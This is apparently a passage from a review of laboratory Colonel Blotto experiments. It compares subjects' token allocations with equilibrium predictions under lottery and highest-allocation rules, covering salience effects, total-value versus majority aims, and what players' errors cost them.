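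Chowdhury and colleagues tested whether people spend too much on a battlefield simply because it stands out. At Chapman University in California, 320 subjects played 20 rounds under the lottery rule, each against a random, anonymous opponent. The battlefields were four boxes on a screen, worth 60 points in total. Each player had 200 tokens, except in some versions where one side had 160. After each round, subjects saw both allocations and watched a roulette arrow decide each box. They earned a dollar for every 20 points they won in five randomly chosen rounds.

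One of the four boxes was the target. In one version it was worth the same 15 points as the others but had a black circle instead of a white one. In other versions it was worth slightly more or slightly less. The table shows the average share of the budget that players with 200 tokens put on the target. Each version had 32 such players.

| Target box | Budgets | Predicted share | Observed share |
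|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the others | 200 and 200 | 25% | 25.7% |
| Black circle, same value | 200 and 200 | 25% | 27.3% |
| Worth 16.5, others 14.5 | 200 and 200 | 27.5% | 31.7% |
| Worth 13.5, others 15.5 | 200 and 200 | 22.5% | 19.3% |
| Same as the others | 200 and 160 | 25% | 24.8% |
| Black circle, same value | 200 and 160 | 25% | 26.1% |
| Worth 16.5, others 14.5 | 200 and 160 | 27.5% | 33.0% |

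When the boxes were identical, the average allocation almost exactly matched the equilibrium. Subjects overspent on a box with a distinctive colour, and overspent more on a box worth more than the others. A box worth 14 percent more than each of the others received 39 percent more tokens. Subjects underspent on a box worth slightly less.

The black circle makes one box stand out but changes no payoff, and the game has only one equilibrium, so the theory gives no reason to favour the black box. Beliefs about the opponent do not explain the extra tokens, since the best reply to moderate overspending there is to spend slightly less. The observed shares would be a best reply only if a subject expected the opponent to put more than 80 percent of its budget on the black box, and fewer than one allocation in 200 did so.

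Earlier experiments had found that people favour some places in a row over others, which could have confused the results. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore shuffled the boxes on the screen every round and told the subjects so. Average spending did not differ between positions.

The experimenters chose the value of 16.5 by working backwards from the black circle. If subjects had treated winning the black box as worth a little more, their spending on it would have been the equilibrium for values of about 16.5 and 14.5. When a box was actually worth 16.5, subjects also spent well above the new equilibrium on it.

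The evidence that value affected allocations is stronger than the evidence that colour did. With equal budgets, the black box's share fell from 28.2 percent in the first ten rounds to 26.4 percent in the last ten, too close to 25 percent to detect a difference with 32 subjects. The more valuable box's share barely changed, from 31.6 to 31.7 percent. Each equal-budget version also ran in only two sessions, and subjects in a session met each other repeatedly, so their choices were not fully independent.

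### What the errors cost

With equal budgets, a player expects 30 points in equilibrium. Chowdhury and colleagues calculated that the subjects' actual allocations would have earned about 0.6 points less, a loss of 2 percent, against an opponent who played the equilibrium. The largest loss, 4 percent, came from players with 200 tokens against 160 when the target was worth more. These figures are based on each subject splitting the remaining tokens evenly over the other three boxes, so they exclude any loss from an uneven split.

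Most of these losses came from individual allocations that varied widely around the average, not from salience. Subjects lost 0.59 points when all the boxes were identical, even though their average allocation was nearly perfect, and 0.60 when one box was worth more. A player who put exactly 31.7 percent on the more valuable box in every round would have lost only 0.06 points.

Small errors are cheap because, in equilibrium, a token earns the same on every battlefield, so moving a few makes almost no difference. Suppose the opponent spends in proportion to value, and a player spends 1 + d_i times the proportional amount on battlefield i. For small errors, the player loses approximately this fraction of its equilibrium payoff:

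XY/(X + Y)² · Σ (v_i/V) d_i².

With equal budgets, the first factor is 1/4, so being 10 percent off on every battlefield reduces the payoff by about 0.25 percent, and being 20 percent off reduces it by about 1 percent. By this formula, the 2 percent loss in the experiment corresponds to a typical error of about 14 tokens per box, when each box should have received about 50.

Flat payoffs also make it hard to learn from experience. Even a perfect player's score in this game varies by about 15 points from round to round, so a subject who loses 0.6 points a round would need hundreds of rounds to notice it from earnings alone, and the subjects played only 20. In the second half, their allocations became significantly steadier in four of the seven versions, but the average share on the target did not change significantly in any.

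### Total value or a majority

Duffy and Matros asked whether people change their allocations when the aim changes from winning as much value as possible to winning more than half of it. Each of their 144 subjects, undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh, had 120 tokens to divide among four battlefields under the lottery rule. Every subject played 20 rounds with each aim, in random pairs within fixed groups of six. Half the sessions started with one aim and half with the other, and the subjects did not know that the aim would change. The battlefields were worth 35, 30, 25 and 10 for half the subjects, and 45, 25, 20 and 10 for the other half.

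Subjects were paid for one round under each aim, at 20 cents a point. Under the total-value aim, players kept the points they won, while under the majority aim the winner of the round received 100 points and the loser nothing. The predicted allocation is proportional to value under the total-value aim and, because budgets were equal, follows the Banzhaf index under the majority aim.

| Values | Aim | Predicted tokens | Average, all 20 rounds | Average, last 5 rounds |
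|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35, 30, 25, 10 | Total value | 42, 36, 30, 12 | 44.6, 39.7, 27.7, 8.0 | 44.7, 39.0, 28.2, 8.2 |
| 35, 30, 25, 10 | Majority | 40, 40, 40, 0 | 34.7, 45.1, 35.9, 4.3 | 33.3, 45.9, 36.2, 2.9 |
| 45, 25, 20, 10 | Total value | 54, 30, 24, 12 | 60.1, 31.8, 19.1, 9.0 | 61.4, 31.2, 18.7, 8.7 |
| 45, 25, 20, 10 | Majority | 60, 20, 20, 20 | 58.9, 22.7, 19.4, 18.9 | 56.9, 22.8, 20.6, 19.8 |

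Bids on the battlefield worth 10 show most clearly that subjects understood the aims. With the total-value aim, subjects spent 8 or 9 tokens on it whatever the other values were. With the majority aim, they spent 18.9 tokens on it when it could decide the result and only 4.3 when it never could, though more than half of the bids in the latter case were above zero.

When subjects aimed to maximize total value, they overspent on the two most valuable battlefields and underspent on the other two. Chowdhury and colleagues point out that this fits their own finding about salience. The results fit it less well when subjects aimed to win a majority. In the first set of values, the three most valuable battlefields are equally important for a majority, yet subjects put about 10 fewer tokens on the one worth 35 than on the one worth 30. Duffy and Matros suggest that subjects expected their opponents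 to target the highest or the lowest of the three.

Individual allocations were closer to the prediction when subjects aimed to maximize total value than when they aimed to win a majority. Using regressions, Duffy and Matros estimate that the typical gap was roughly 13 to 15 tokens per battlefield with the total-value aim and 17 to 20 with the majority aim. They attribute the difference to the fact that dividing tokens in proportion to value is easier than counting how often each battlefield decides the majority. Subjects who were far from one prediction also tended to be far from the other, with a correlation of about 0.5.

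Experience helped only a little. In the last five rounds, none of the four average bids in the majority game with values 45, 25, 20 and 10 differed significantly from the prediction. In the total-value game with the same values, the average bid on the largest battlefield rose from 60.1 to 61.4 tokens, slightly further above the predicted 54. Subjects who saw the values listed from lowest to highest spent up to 5 tokens more on the most valuable battlefield.

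Duffy and Matros also found that the equilibrium allocation was the best reply to the average bids in all four cases, and take this as a reason to keep the equilibrium as the benchmark. The square-root formula gives the same result for total value, where the best reply to the average bids of (60.1, 31.8, 19.1, 9.0) is about (54.2, 30.1, 23.8, 11.9), which rounds to the equilibrium. But this is weak evidence of how well the subjects played, because the best reply changes so slowly near the equilibrium that many other averages would have given the same result. The average bids would have earned 49.7 points against an equilibrium opponent, instead of 50.

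### One large battlefield and several small ones

Under the highest-allocation rule, players randomize in equilibrium, so researchers can compare only averages and frequencies with the theory. Montero, Possajennikov and colleagues studied games in which a player wins by taking either one large battlefield and any small one, or all the small ones (*Majoritarian Blotto Contests with Asymmetric Battlefields*, 2015). Young had analysed two of these games in 1978 as contests between lobbyists who buy votes.

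At the University of Nottingham, 148 undergraduates played 45 rounds in fixed pairs. Each had 120 tokens per round, and the player who won more points earned 50 pence. A control game had three battlefields of equal value. Five battlefields allow more than nine million allocations, so Montero and colleagues computed the equilibria numerically.

| Values | Proportional share for the large battlefield | Predicted share | Observed, all rounds | Observed, last 15 rounds |
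|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 33% | 33% | 35% | 34% |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 40% | 50% | 42% | 42% |
| 3, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 43% | 58% | 49% | 47% |

The theory predicts more than a proportional share here, because a player who loses the large battlefield has to win every small one. Subjects allocated significantly more than a proportional share only in the game with five battlefields, and still much less than predicted. In the game with four, the 42 percent did not differ significantly from 40. The large battlefield always came first on the screen, and in the control game the first battlefield also received slightly more than its share, at least in the early rounds.

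The 49 percent in the largest game is harder to interpret because the large battlefield is more important for winning and also stands out, and both push spending up. This design, unlike the one with the black circle, cannot separate the two effects.

Subjects also concentrated their tokens too much. In over 90 percent of rounds, equilibrium players put tokens on more battlefields than they need to win. This protects them if they lose one, and lets them win battlefields that the opponent has left empty. Suppose an opponent in the control game splits 120 tokens evenly over two of the three battlefields, chosen at random. The allocation (61, 58, 1) then wins two times out of three. Subjects put tokens on only the battlefields they needed to win in 42 percent of control rounds and about a third of rounds in the other two games, although they did this less with experience.

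A 2014 experiment by Avrahami and others also used the highest-allocation rule, with eight battlefields of different value. Chowdhury and colleagues report that subjects left some battlefields empty and overspent on those most likely to count. Subjects did the same when all the battlefields were equal, so salience cannot fully explain this behavior.

Predictability matters much more under this rule. Montero and colleagues found that subjects who changed their allocation more from round to round won more often. Some players were clearly better than others. In one pair, the stronger player won 34 of the 45 rounds.

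*Majoritarian Contests with Asymmetric Battlefields* (Montero, Possajennikov and colleagues, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, measures how much an opponent could exploit the subjects' habits. In each game, the best single allocation against everything the subjects played would have won about two thirds of the time, versus half in equilibrium. In Chowdhury and colleagues' equal-budget games under the lottery rule, a perfect reply would have gained only about 2 percent.

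In the game with five battlefields, the best counter-allocation put only 11 of its 120 tokens on the large battlefield. Real opponents often spent heavily there and nothing on some of the small battlefields, so a player could do well by giving up the large one. A subject who spent less than 58 percent on it was therefore not necessarily making a mistake.

### Mistakes and other aims

An allocation can seem to contradict the theory only because the analyst has assumed the wrong aim. In Duffy and Matros' majority game, subjects' pay depended on winning a majority. With battlefields worth 45, 25, 20 and 10, they put 18.9 tokens on the smallest. That is close to the right amount for winning a majority, 20, but 58 percent more than the 12 in Friedman's equilibrium, where spending is proportional to value.

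A player who pursues the wrong aim can lose often under the highest-allocation rule. Suppose a player in the game with values 3, 1, 1, 1 and 1 uses an equilibrium strategy for maximizing total value when only winning a majority counts. The player's spending is then uniformly distributed between 0 and 103 tokens on the large battlefield and between 0 and 34 on each small one. An opponent who puts 86 tokens on the large battlefield and 34 on a small one is certain to win the small one and wins the large one, and so a majority, five times out of six.

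Subjects may also care about more than points. Risk aversion, which Chowdhury and colleagues consider, might lead a player to concentrate tokens to make some winnings more secure, but it cannot explain why subjects favoured a black circle over white ones of equal value. Risk attitudes cannot matter in the majority games, where a player either wins the round or loses it.

Alternatively, people may enjoy winning a conspicuous target, or its capture may have symbolic value, as with a famous building in wartime. That extra value then belongs in v_i, and if only one side gains it, the players' valuations differ.

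Overspending on the box worth 16.5 points is harder to explain. The subjects' pay depended only on points, the equilibrium was unique, and no plausible belief about the opponent justified the extra tokens. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that a player could exploit this habit by making a target more conspicuous, so that the opponent wastes resources on it. In their game the gain would be tiny. Against an opponent who puts 31.7 percent of their tokens on the more valuable box, the best reply is to put 54.8 tokens there instead of the equilibrium 55, and the player gains only about 0.06 points out of 30 from the opponent's bias.
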